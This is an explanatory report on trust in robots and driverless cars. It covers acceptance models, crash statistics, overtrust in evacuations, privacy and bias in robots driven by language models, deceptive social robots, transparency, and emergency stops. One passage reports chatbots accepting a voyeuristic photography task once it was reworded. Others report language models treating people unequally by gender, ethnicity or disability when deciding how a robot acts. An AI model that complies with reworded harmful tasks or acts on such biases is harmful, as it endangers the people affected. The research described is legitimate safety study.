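To test the model, researchers would have to measure the robot's real properties, such as collisions per thousand hours, and separately measure what users believe about those properties. They would also have to observe whether people use the robot, because someone who says they would use it may not. Use can also be unsafe, so it helps to look at how people behave around the robot. *How to achieve human-centered automation* (Legler and Bullinger, 2025) considers trust in industrial robots in relation to both the intention to use them and safety-critical behaviour.

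The researchers would then estimate the strength of each link, or path. A standardised path coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which one variable changes when another rises by one standard deviation, with the other causes held constant. Suppose the path from system health to safety is 0.5 and the path from safety to trustiness is 0.4. The indirect effect of health through safety is

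0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

If the total effect of health on trustiness is also 0.20, health has no direct effect. If the total is 0.35, the remaining 0.15 comes from a direct effect or from indirect effects through other factors, such as reliability. Estimates like these would show whether health is related to trustiness only indirectly. Repeating them for household robots and for cars would show whether the weights differ.

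The "only" in "only if it has both" needs a separate test, because in He and colleagues' model excellent performance cannot make up for a lack of trustiness. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 for worthiness and 0.1 for trustiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another scores 0.5 for each. Both average 0.5, but multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the first robot and 0.25 for the second. The model requires something like multiplication. Many statistical models of acceptance add the effects instead, and a study that does so cannot test this part of the claim.

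A 2026 study of cooking robots comes closer to such a test than anything He and colleagues offer. In *What Makes People Trust Robots?*, Nandi (2026) describes the study, published in *Scientific Reports* as *A risk-based view of trust in human–machine collaboration on cooking robots*. It surveyed 201 people in China, recruited through online communities, and used a statistical method that estimates all the paths in a model together. It identified four factors associated with trust: empathy, competence, reciprocity and assurance, which here means trust in institutions. It also modelled how trust relates to perceived risk, to the intention to adopt a cooking robot, and to use.

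Competence resembles worthiness, and assurance is somewhat like compliance with the law. Empathy and reciprocity don't clearly fit any of the five properties, except perhaps interaction. So a model that starts from people's beliefs includes rather different factors from one that starts from engineering.

The study still falls short of a proper test. It measured both trust and use through the same online survey, rather than observing people cook. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because people who already use a robot may come to trust it, or may say they do to justify the purchase. And if the respondents were all users, as Nandi's summary suggests, the sample leaves out the people we would most like to hear from, those who had rejected cooking robots.

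Some of those people are in South Korea. The newspaper Asia Business Daily (2026) interviewed the owner of a Mexican restaurant who bought an automatic stir-fryer and sent it back. It was convenient for frying two or three kilograms of meat at a time, but someone had to change and wash the wok whenever the order changed, which slowed the kitchen down at its busiest times. The machine did not save enough work for the owner to cut staff. Another man gave up on a robot arm for his parents' soup restaurant because the arm alone would have cost 40 to 50 million won. At Kyochon, a fried-chicken chain that helped develop a frying robot, 23 of about 1,362 Korean branches have one.

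These are anecdotes and one chain's figures, but they record what people did. They support the worthiness half of the model, since the robots failed because of cost, cleaning and labour, and nobody in these cases seems to have been afraid of them.

### What makes people trust a robot

There is more research on the trustworthiness half of the question, but most of it studies trust itself. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 empirical studies and combined the results of those that reported enough data. Ten studies reported correlations and eleven reported experimental comparisons.

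A robot's performance had the strongest correlation with trust, at r = 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this suggests performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. The correlation for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality, human-likeness and how close it was to the person, was only 0.03. Characteristics of the human (0.09) and the environment (0.11) also correlated weakly with trust.

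In the experiments, better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, though this estimate comes from only two studies. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with the better robot trusted it more than about 76% of people with the worse robot trusted theirs. The robot's attributes made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations in the eight studies that varied them.

This evidence mostly supports He and colleagues, because people's trust does respond to how well a robot works. But Hancock and colleagues counted reliability, false alarms and failure rates as performance, and in He and colleagues' model these contribute to both worthiness and trustiness. The evidence therefore does little to show that users see the two as separate qualities. The result for attributes supports He and colleagues less, because the experiments suggest that people will trust a robot more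 if its manufacturer gives it a friendlier personality, even if it collides with people just as often.

Two military cases in the same article show how much trust in robots can vary. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Soldiers in Iraq distrusted an armed robot called SWORD because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and they never used it in the field even though it was fully operational. He and colleagues' model predicts this distrust, which was probably wise.

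Hancock and colleagues warned that their 2011 findings on human characteristics may have reflected a shortage of studies. Their update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), found significant influences on trust in all three categories: the person, the robot and the context. If so, two people can differ fairly predictably in how much they trust the same robot with the same safety record, and a model based only on the robot's properties cannot explain the difference.

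According to TRT World's *Do Europeans trust robot-assisted surgery?*, researchers analysed answers from 27,901 people across the 28 countries then in the EU. Previous experience with robots and a belief that robots are easy to use predicted trust in robotic surgery. Ease of use is an odd reason for a patient to trust a surgical robot, because the surgeon operates it. People's reasons for mistrust also grew with experience.

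All of this research depends on measuring trust, and researchers do not agree on how to do so. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), de Souza, Sousa and colleagues reviewed 34 articles from 2014 to 2024 on trust between people and robots. Ten of them did not define trust at all, and another ten or so made up their own definition. Nine measured it with questions written for the occasion, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", while seven used a validated scale. Different studies may thus be measuring different things under one name. (The review itself needed another proofread. Its introduction opens with a stray paragraph about a sales-forecasting competition, and some of its percentages use a total of 32 articles instead of 34.)

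Hancock and colleagues had noticed another weakness in 2011, which was that nearly all the studies asked people about their trust only once, after a single interaction. What people say about a robot does not always match how they act.

### Following a robot that has failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at Georgia Tech that observed people's behavior. Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task, to learn how it behaved. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, although a separate doorway was marked with exit signs.

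Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Some of those who followed the robot had already seen it make mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

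This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people accept only robots that deserve acceptance. He and colleagues define acceptance to include following a robot, so they cannot reply that the participants obeyed the robot without accepting it. They could say that the participants mistakenly believed the robot was trustworthy. That is plausible, but it adds the step about belief that their account lacks.

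Volunteers in the experiment may have assumed that the organisers would not let them come to harm, and may have followed the robot because they thought it was part of the test. The 42 participants also did not all see the same kind of failure, so 37 out of 42 is not an estimate of how often people follow a robot after any particular mistake. Still, it is realistic to worry that people evacuating an unfamiliar, smoky building would not question an emergency robot, because they may also assume that whoever installed it knew what they were doing.

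The same research group had found the opposite in simulations, where people could lose much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested ways for the robot to regain trust with 319 participants in a simulated office evacuation. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave people further reasons to trust it. Each method could restore trust if the robot used it when asking the person to trust it again, but not immediately after the mistake.

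The difference between the results in smoke and in simulation suggests that we should be careful about using people's behaviour on a screen to predict what they will do in an emergency. The apology results are concerning for a different reason, which is that even a well-timed apology does not repair a faulty sensor. If a robot's maker measures success by whether people will follow it again, well-timed apologies will look like an improvement even when the robot is just as likely to lead people the wrong way.

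### Safer cars and wary passengers

Driverless cars allow a test in the other direction, because there is a lot of data on both their crashes and their public image. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the places where it operates. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Their rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than that of human drivers, at 0.67 per million miles against an estimated 3.77. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

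Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on its estimate of the human crash rate. It excluded freeways, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be large, at about 74%.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in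 Austin, where the rate was 4% higher than for humans but the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways in that period, so we can learn little from the results about freeway driving. The cars often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. The IIHS also had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. No other company supplied its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

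With these reservations, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong. Yet many people are still uneasy about driverless cars, which we might not expect if trustworthiness led to acceptance. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. According to the breakdown in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026), 63% of Americans were uncomfortable with riding in one and 31% were comfortable. Singapore was almost evenly split, with 43% comfortable and 44% uncomfortable.

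Americans' attitudes toward self-driving cars did not improve steadily as the cars drove more miles. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then dipped to 66% in 2024 (Telematics Wire, *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, 2024). The share of Americans who would trust one was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025 (Kelley Blue Book, 2025). Fear increased in the same years that the IIHS found Waymo's crash rate to be well below that of human drivers. Well-publicised incidents are a likely reason.

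People also seem to want autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. In a Cox Automotive survey described in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 64% said they would want an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Jonathan Adkins, head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026) that we have expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. But 82% fewer injury crashes would surely count as significantly safer, so an excessive standard cannot be the whole explanation. Many people may not know or believe the figures.

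Some of the wariness is reasonable. The surveys ask about driverless cars in general, but the best evidence concerns one company in a handful of mostly warm American cities. In a Toronto poll reported by HeadTopics (2026), the most common main worry in the published results was how the cars would cope with a Canadian winter, and data from Phoenix cannot show that. He and colleagues could also fairly say that a low injury rate does not make a car trustworthy in their full sense, because crash rates don't measure security, privacy or the other properties on their list.

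Other objections have little to do with how the car behaves. Auto Express reports that more than 60% of Britons expect driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* (2026), most respondents felt uncomfortable even though they tended to believe these cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

Price also affects acceptance. When the Toronto pollsters offered a Waymo and a car with a driver at the same price and with the same wait, 15% chose the Waymo and 71% chose the car with a driver. When the Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27% chose it, although the discount did not change its safety. This fits the idea that worthiness affects acceptance, but it also suggests that some people will accept a ride they have doubts about if it is cheaper, which would not happen if both qualities were strictly required.

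### Why a good ride is weak evidence

In the Cox survey, 83% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi had a better view of autonomous vehicles afterwards. About one in five respondents had ridden in one, but in a survey of 8,567 US adults earlier in the year, Batur and Pendyala (2026) found that only about one in fourteen had. The riders had chosen to get in, so they were probably more open to the technology than most people. Still, experience may well be the quickest way to increase acceptance.

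Unfortunately, one ride tells the passenger almost nothing about safety. At the human rate in Waymo's analysis, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is

5 × 3.77 / 1,000,000 = 0.000019,

or about 1 in 53,000. A car 100 times as dangerous as a human driver would still complete about 529 out of 530 such trips without an injury crash. Nearly all its passengers would get out reassured. They would have learned whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, which is useful to know, but it is evidence about comfort and competence, not about rare crashes.

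Rides can therefore raise acceptance of a dangerous car about as much as acceptance of a safe one. The evidence suggests that Waymo's passengers are right to think its cars are safe, but if they know this, they know it from crash statistics and not from their rides.

### Aiming for trust that matches performance

People can therefore trust a robot too much or too little. Hancock and colleagues warn that too much trust leads people to misuse a robot, and too little leads them not to use it. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, also links the wrong level of trust to misuse, abuse and disuse. A designer should aim for trust that matches how well the robot performs in the situation at hand, which researchers call calibrated trust.

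Acceptance rates do not measure whether people accept robots because they are trustworthy. Suppose an evacuation robot gives directions 100 times, and 90 of them are right. One group of people always follows it, including the 10 times it is wrong. Another group has a clear display of how certain the robot is, and follows 80 of the right directions and 2 of the wrong ones. The second group has a lower acceptance rate, 82% rather than 100%, even though it rejects most of the wrong directions.

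| | Always follow | Follow with a certainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Right directions followed | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong directions followed | 10 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 82% |

The first group has the higher acceptance rate, but it follows eight more wrong directions as well as ten more right ones. The second group is better off if following a wrong direction does more than 1.25 times as much harm as following a right one does good, which seems very likely in a fire. If so, a maker that tried to raise the second group's acceptance rate to 100% would make its product worse.

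The right correction depends on whether people trust a robot more or less than it deserves. Ayanna Howard, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, argued in the World Economic Forum article that robots which evoke trust should also be designed to reduce it when it would harm the person. An evacuation robot that can no longer determine its position could stop giving directions and point people to the marked exits. Similarly, the IIHS notes that many drivers place too much trust in cars that steer and brake but still need an attentive driver. The makers of these systems should try to lower that trust, even if doing so conflicts with their marketing.

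The public may trust driverless taxis with a good safety record too little, and more acceptance could prevent injuries. Free rides and friendly voices could increase acceptance, but they would work equally well for a company with a poor record. Published crash and mileage data, broken down by city and checked by outsiders, would help only the companies that deserve it. The IIHS wants better national data collection partly because regulators currently cannot calculate a crash rate for any company that does not disclose its mileage.

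## How are privacy, bias, deception and opacity handled in robots now?

A robot that rarely crashes can still film people without their consent, treat some people worse than others, mislead a lonely owner, or act in ways nobody can explain. These concerns belong to the immediate phase. Engineers have at least a partial remedy for each, but the remedies can conflict. For instance, a video log can help an accident investigator, but it also intrudes on the privacy of everyone who walked past the robot.

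### What a robot's cameras record

A mobile robot has to sense its surroundings, whereas a website can work without knowing what its visitors look like. The hospital delivery robot must detect people to avoid them, and a camera that detects people also captures their faces, their visitors and the medicines on their bedside tables. In a home, the robot's map shows the layout of the rooms, and its log may show when the owner is usually out. The owner chose the robot and could have read its privacy policy, but a visitor or a cleaner had no such choice.

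The main human-centric way to protect privacy is to collect less data and keep it on the robot. With on-device processing, the robot analyses images on its own computer and sends out only the results. A robot whose camera takes ten one-megabyte images a second would transfer 36 gigabytes an hour if it uploaded them all. If it sends a 40-byte note for each image, such as "person, 2.1 metres, moving left", it transfers 1.44 megabytes an hour, and nobody can reconstruct a face from the notes. The maker can also have the robot delete images within seconds, blur faces or stay out of certain rooms.

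Keeping pictures on the robot protects well against leaks from the maker's servers, but less well against other threats. Someone who breaks into the robot itself can still watch through its camera. Short notes such as "person, bathroom, 3 a.m." can also be revealing. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* that the numerical "fingerprints" some learning systems use to represent people may themselves count as biometric data, so a robot that deletes every photograph could still hold data that identifies its owner.

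Developers also want the images because they need pictures of real homes to train their models. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and that contract workers who labelled the images had shared some of them on social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to share their data, though they presumably did not expect the images to be posted online.

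Data limits also don't protect people when the person giving the orders is the threat. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots from December 2023 to judge tasks for a robot. All four rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted the same offence when it was worded as an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

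Some people want a robot to monitor them. According to The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), care technology is currently best at monitoring and prompting, and systems that detect a fall and alert someone are far more mature than robots that could help the person up. A privacy-conscious design would send the alert without video, but a relative may want the video to see whether to call an ambulance. It seems best to let the older person decide in advance whether to share it.

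### Robots that treat people unequally

Bias can enter a robot at several points. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin, which matters because a car cannot yield to someone it has not detected. But most recent experiments concern a later step, in which a model trained on internet data determines how the robot treats people it has detected.

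In what they believe were the first such experiments, Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, an OpenAI model for matching images to text. Two blocks lay on a table, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, and the arm received commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Over 1.3 million trials, it packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. When the command mentioned a "criminal block", it chose Black men's faces about 10% more often than when the command mentioned a "person block".

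The largest gap between groups was nearly 12 percentage points. Differences were statistically significant in 27 of the 28 comparisons, but this is less informative than their size, because even a tiny difference can be significant with so many trials.

Equal rates would not have solved the problem, because a photograph of a face does not show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal. Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should refuse such commands. It left both blocks alone in only 33% of trials, and they point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. This is a good criticism of the robot, though a stopped robot would also refuse harmless commands.

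Azeem and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, unfinished sentences from a robot's point of view and measured the probability of each possible ending. One sentence was about how much a factory robot should trust a particular person. GPT-3.5 gave "low" a probability above 70% for people described as mute or as "gypsy". When choosing between a disabled and a non-disabled person to cook dinner, it almost always chose the non-disabled person, whatever the disability. It also predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the words refer to the same group. Mistral gave disgust the highest probability as the robot's facial expression on seeing an Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish person.

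The models had to pick one of the given endings and could not object to the question, which probably made the results worse. Their results also differed, as Mistral on average gave most tasks to people from less powerful groups. Both models are now at least three years old.

Newer models still show some bias. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, started from evidence that Black pedestrians in the US wait about 32% longer for drivers to yield. They had an AI model describe photographs of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and kept 3,157 descriptions after checking them. They then added a detail about the pedestrian, left the rest of the scene unchanged, and asked language models whether the car should stop.

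Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes that did not mention gender, but in only 61% of scenes with a female pedestrian and 10% of scenes with a pedestrian described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped in 95% of scenes with paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of scenes with people with other disabilities. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with a few differences of around half a percentage point. The size of the bias depends heavily on the model, which is a reason to test each one before it goes into a car.

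Models that worked directly from photographs did worse for everyone. Even when a model classified a scene as one where the pedestrian meant to cross and the car needed to stop, the typical stopping rate was between 1% and 30%, depending on the model. One model stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned. Such a model is unfit to drive, both because it rarely stops for pedestrians and because it treats them unequally.

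### Removing personal details

If a detail such as gender makes a model drive worse, engineers can remove it from the description the model receives. This seems promising, because Yoldas and colleagues found that models on average decided to stop more often without demographic details. But it would take some effort, because the model that turned their photographs into text mentioned gender 258 times in 3,346 descriptions without being asked to.

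Filtering is harder with images, where a person's appearance is part of the data the car needs. It can also remove information a driver should have, such as that a pedestrian is blind and cannot make eye contact, or uses a wheelchair and may need longer to cross. Fair treatment in these cases means taking the disability into account, which Qwen-3 did, but in the wrong direction.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tried adding noise. Their simulated robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two equally distant staff members: Tom, a 25-year-old Asian, or Mary, a 55-year-old American. Over 100 runs, three OpenAI models consistently sent the robot to Mary, who would have ended up with all the work. Because Tom and Mary differ in age, gender and background, this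 result alone does not show which difference mattered.

The researchers then randomised the personal details using differential privacy, which limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one input. A number called ε sets the limit. In the simplest form of differential privacy, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another, where e is about 2.72.

Suppose the robot always goes to the person whose file has Mary's details, and the software swaps the two files at random 27% of the time. Mary then gets 73 of every 100 documents and Tom gets 27, a ratio of 2.7, which corresponds to ε = 1. If the software swaps the files half the time, ε is 0 and each of them gets 50. Liu and colleagues proved a more general version of this link between privacy and fairness, and in their experiment the robot divided the work more evenly as ε fell.

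A robot that delivers letters does not need to know anyone's age or race, so deleting these details would be simpler than adding noise to them. Noise is more useful when the software needs some of the information. However, Liu and colleagues accept that too much noise can spoil decisions that depend on a personal characteristic, as some clinical decisions do. They also found that adding noise to other data, such as office locations or working hours, sometimes makes the outcome less fair.

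Privacy can also hinder fairness, because an auditor has to know who belongs to which group to find out whether a robot treats groups differently. GPT-4o refused to guess the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs. This is a sensible protection, but it meant Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of their image tests.

### When a useful robot depends on an illusion

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) contains a well-known rule against robot deception. The fourth of its five principles is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature" should be transparent. A British group drafted the principles in 2010 and put them online in 2011, before their formal publication in 2016.

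The obvious objection is that many social robots work only because people respond to them as if they were alive. A robotic cat comforts a care-home resident by purring as though it enjoys her company. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) report that researchers disagree about what counts as deception in robotics and whether designers should always avoid it. In *Vulnerable users* (2017), Collins questions whether the fourth principle correctly describes what robots are and how people relate to them.

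The principle is easier to defend if we separate deception from exploitation. A robot cat's purr creates an illusion that benefits the resident. If the cat whimpered until she renewed a subscription, the illusion would benefit the manufacturer at her expense. The principle clearly forbids the whimpering, but whether it also forbids the purring depends on how much transparency it requires. A label on the cat is easy to provide, but a resident with dementia may forget what it means, and correcting her every morning would be cruel.

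In ERR Novaator's *Tehasehallist koju koliv robot peab esmalt võitma inimese usalduse* (September 2026), Karl Kruusamäe, a professor of collaborative robotics at the University of Tartu, describes a harder case, a robot at a hospital in Tartu, Estonia, that helps withdrawn children to open up and distracts them during blood tests. It waves and says a few words, and the child may not notice the needle. The child believes they are talking to the robot, but a member of the medical staff controls it completely, so Kruusamäe says it cannot say or do anything the staff have not allowed for.

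Human-centric AI requires full human control, but here that control is also the source of the deception. The child knows that the robot is a machine but not that an adult is controlling it. This matters most if the child tells the robot a secret they would not have told a doctor.

On balance the practice seems defensible, because the child benefits, staff can explain the arrangement to the parents, and the hospital plans for the illusion to end. Staff can withdraw the robot once the child has gained enough skill and confidence, and Kruusamäe says the child's new skills carry over to conversations with people. He gives no figures for how often they do, and the argument for the robot would be much weaker if children opened up only to it. Staff should also decide beforehand what to do with anything a child confides.

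Companion robots for older people raise the same question of whether the illusion encourages contact with other people. The Conversation describes a pilot scheme in England in which AI personas talk to older people who are waiting for a human volunteer. The organisers intend the personas to supplement the volunteers, and the article suggests that such technology is most useful when it encourages people to see their friends. It also cites research in which older people's acceptance of companion robots depended partly on whether they felt in control.

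Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* concedes that no technical step would prevent an unscrupulous manufacturer from building robots that exploit naive or vulnerable users, though the damage to its reputation if caught is a deterrent. In an interview posted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog says that home robots will learn far more about what appeals to us than websites do. He argues that if we want robots to be loyal to the people who buy them, their makers must not earn money by selling those people's data.

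### Explaining what a robot did

People need different information from a transparent robot. When a delivery robot stops in a corridor, a nurse wants to know why and whether to move it, and a visitor wants to know whether it is filming. After a collision, an investigator wants to know what the robot sensed and did in the preceding seconds.

The engineering standard IEEE 7001 sets separate transparency requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a robot can score well for one group and badly for another. The table gives simplified examples for the delivery robot.

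| Person | A lower level | A higher level |
|---|---|---|
| User | A manual explains how the robot generally behaves | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" |
| Bystander | The robot is recognisably a machine | A notice explains what data it collects and who holds the data |
| Investigator | A log contains sensor readings and motor commands | The log also contains the robot's decisions and its reasons for them |

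An event data recorder keeps the log that investigators use, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The robot described earlier hit a nurse after its distance sensor stuck at 4 metres. A robot approaching an obstacle at 1.5 metres per second should record a distance that falls by 15 centimetres every tenth of a second. If the log contains "4.00, 4.00, 4.00" while the wheels were turning, the sensor had almost certainly frozen. Without the log, the hospital might blame the planning software or the nurse.

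Video would help the investigator further, but it would reduce everyone's privacy. One compromise is for the recorder to overwrite its footage continuously and save the last 30 seconds only after a collision or an emergency stop. This would miss slower problems. If a robot regularly served some patients later than others, no single event would cause the footage to be saved, so the hospital would also need long-term delivery records.

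A log of sensor readings and commands may not explain why a large learned model made a decision. An investigator can know exactly what the camera captured and how the arm moved without knowing why one led to the other. It helps if the maker has kept the exact version of the model, because investigators can then rerun it with small changes to the input.

Explanations are more reliable when they come from the mechanism that made the decision. He and colleagues mention a robot that learned routes with a linguistic decision tree, a set of readable rules such as "if the obstacle is near and the left is clear, turn left". When such a robot cites the rule it followed, the explanation is accurate. Azeem and colleagues describe a demonstration by the company Figure in which a robot handed over an apple and used a language model to explain its choice. But a language model may generate a plausible reason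 that had little to do with the action.

Engineers can test a robot's explanation in simulation. If the delivery robot reports that it stopped because the floor was wet, they can run the same scene with a dry floor. If the robot still stops, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Until a maker has done such tests, a nurse should treat the robot's explanation as a useful guess.

### Rules as constraints and rules as costs

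Some choices remain difficult even when everyone can see how the robot made them. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped to unload, and can only get past by crossing a solid line, which it is not allowed to do. A human driver would probably wait a little, check for oncoming traffic and go round.

He and colleagues cite work by the engineers Gerdes and Thornton, who connect ethics in driverless cars to a choice programmers already make between constraints and costs. The car's software typically plans its path by minimising a total cost, subject to constraints. Constraints are limits that no acceptable path may break, while costs are penalties that the software weighs against each other.

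If "do not cross the line" is a constraint, the car stays behind the lorry until the lorry moves, even if the road ahead is empty, but if crossing only carries a penalty, the car can cross when waiting is worse. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay, 50 for crossing the line and 10 million for a collision, and the car expects the lorry to stay for another 120 seconds.

| | Clear view of an empty road | Just before a blind bend |
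|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision if the car crosses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected collision cost | 1 | 200 |
| Total cost of crossing | 51 | 250 |
| Cost of waiting | 120 | 120 |
| Decision | Cross | Wait |

The penalties lead to sensible choices in both places only because of the numbers we chose. If a company raised the penalty for delay to 3 points a second to please impatient passengers, waiting would add 360 points and the car would overtake before the blind bend. Constraints prevent this kind of trade-off, but they can leave the car with nothing it is allowed to do, for example if it must neither cross the line nor stay stopped in a traffic lane.

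A maker can reasonably combine a fixed limit on the risk of hitting someone with a cost for crossing the line, so that no amount of delay justifies a dangerous manoeuvre. Someone still has to choose the limit and the weights. He and colleagues want such decisions to follow regulation rather than an engineer's preference, which seems right because the people in the oncoming lane never agreed to the engineer's choices.

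### Why the trolley problem is a poor guide

He and colleagues also list the trolley problem as a key challenge for ethical design. In its driving version, a crash is unavoidable and the only choice is whom to hit, such as one person or several. They describe virtual experiments by Kallioinen and colleagues in which the choice was between harming child pedestrians or adults, or between harming passengers or pedestrians. Participants judged human drivers and self-driving cars in largely the same way. These results are evidence about moral judgement but give car designers little practical help.

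In the trolley problem, there are two options and the outcome of each is certain. A real car can only estimate where people are and what they will do next, and it can usually brake. It also had earlier choices, such as how fast to drive. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 9 metres from 40, not counting reaction time. Slowing down beside a row of parked vans can therefore prevent the dilemma without the car having to decide whose life is worth more.

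Preparing a car for the dilemma could even do harm. To rank pedestrians, the car would have to classify them by age or other characteristics, and the experiments on bias suggest that models should have less of this information.

The thought experiment makes people state their values openly, which is useful when they set weights and limits. But yielding at a crossing is a far more common decision, as Yoldas and colleagues point out, and mistakes there add up. If cars behaved as Qwen-3 did in their test, about four in ten would not stop for a pedestrian described as a woman, compared with about one in ten when gender was not mentioned.

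## Can a person safely interrupt an autonomous robot at any moment?

A person can usually stop an autonomous robot, but not always safely or in time. He et al. want people to be able to intervene "at any execution point", even if the system is fully autonomous. They insist that interrupting it must not increase the danger, but acknowledge that this can be hard to achieve. They cite work by Veloso showing that a robot is difficult to interrupt mid-task unless its designers provided a proper mechanism for it or somebody cuts the power, which can damage the robot.

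Safe interruption requires a mechanism that acts on the motors, a safe state for the robot to enter, and a person who can judge in time whether to intervene. Factories have had good mechanisms for decades. Safe states are harder to find for robots that walk, carry loads or touch people. The person is often the weakest part, because a robot that rarely fails gives people little reason to keep watching it.

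### What an emergency stop does

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | The brakes clamp on, and the arm may swing off its planned path before it stops |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | The arm can slow down along its path before the brakes lock it |
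| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | The arm holds its position and can restart quickly |

Another standard, ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors unpowered. Category 2 suits routine pauses, such as when a worker reaches in to collect a part. Category 0 works even if the control software has failed. Category 1 is gentler but relies on the controller to brake properly.

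If a large learned model runs the robot, the stop button should bypass the model too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force limits, collision reflexes and fail-safe brakes work independently of the robot's general-purpose reasoning. A spoken "stop" that a language model has to interpret is a useful extra, but it may not help if the model is the cause of the trouble. (Whether a far more capable machine would let people switch it off is a longer-term question.)

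### When standing still is dangerous

Every category of stop leaves the machine motionless, which is usually fine for an arm bolted to a factory floor. But a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when it loses power. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, the energy it would have moving at 4 metres per second. Someone who presses the stop button because the robot is too close to a child could make it fall on the child.

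Stopping is also risky when a robot is carrying or touching someone. If the nursing-home robot freezes halfway through a lift, it leaves the resident hanging in the air. An arm that has trapped a worker's hand will keep it trapped once the brakes lock, which is one reason people need a way to move an industrial robot's joints without power.

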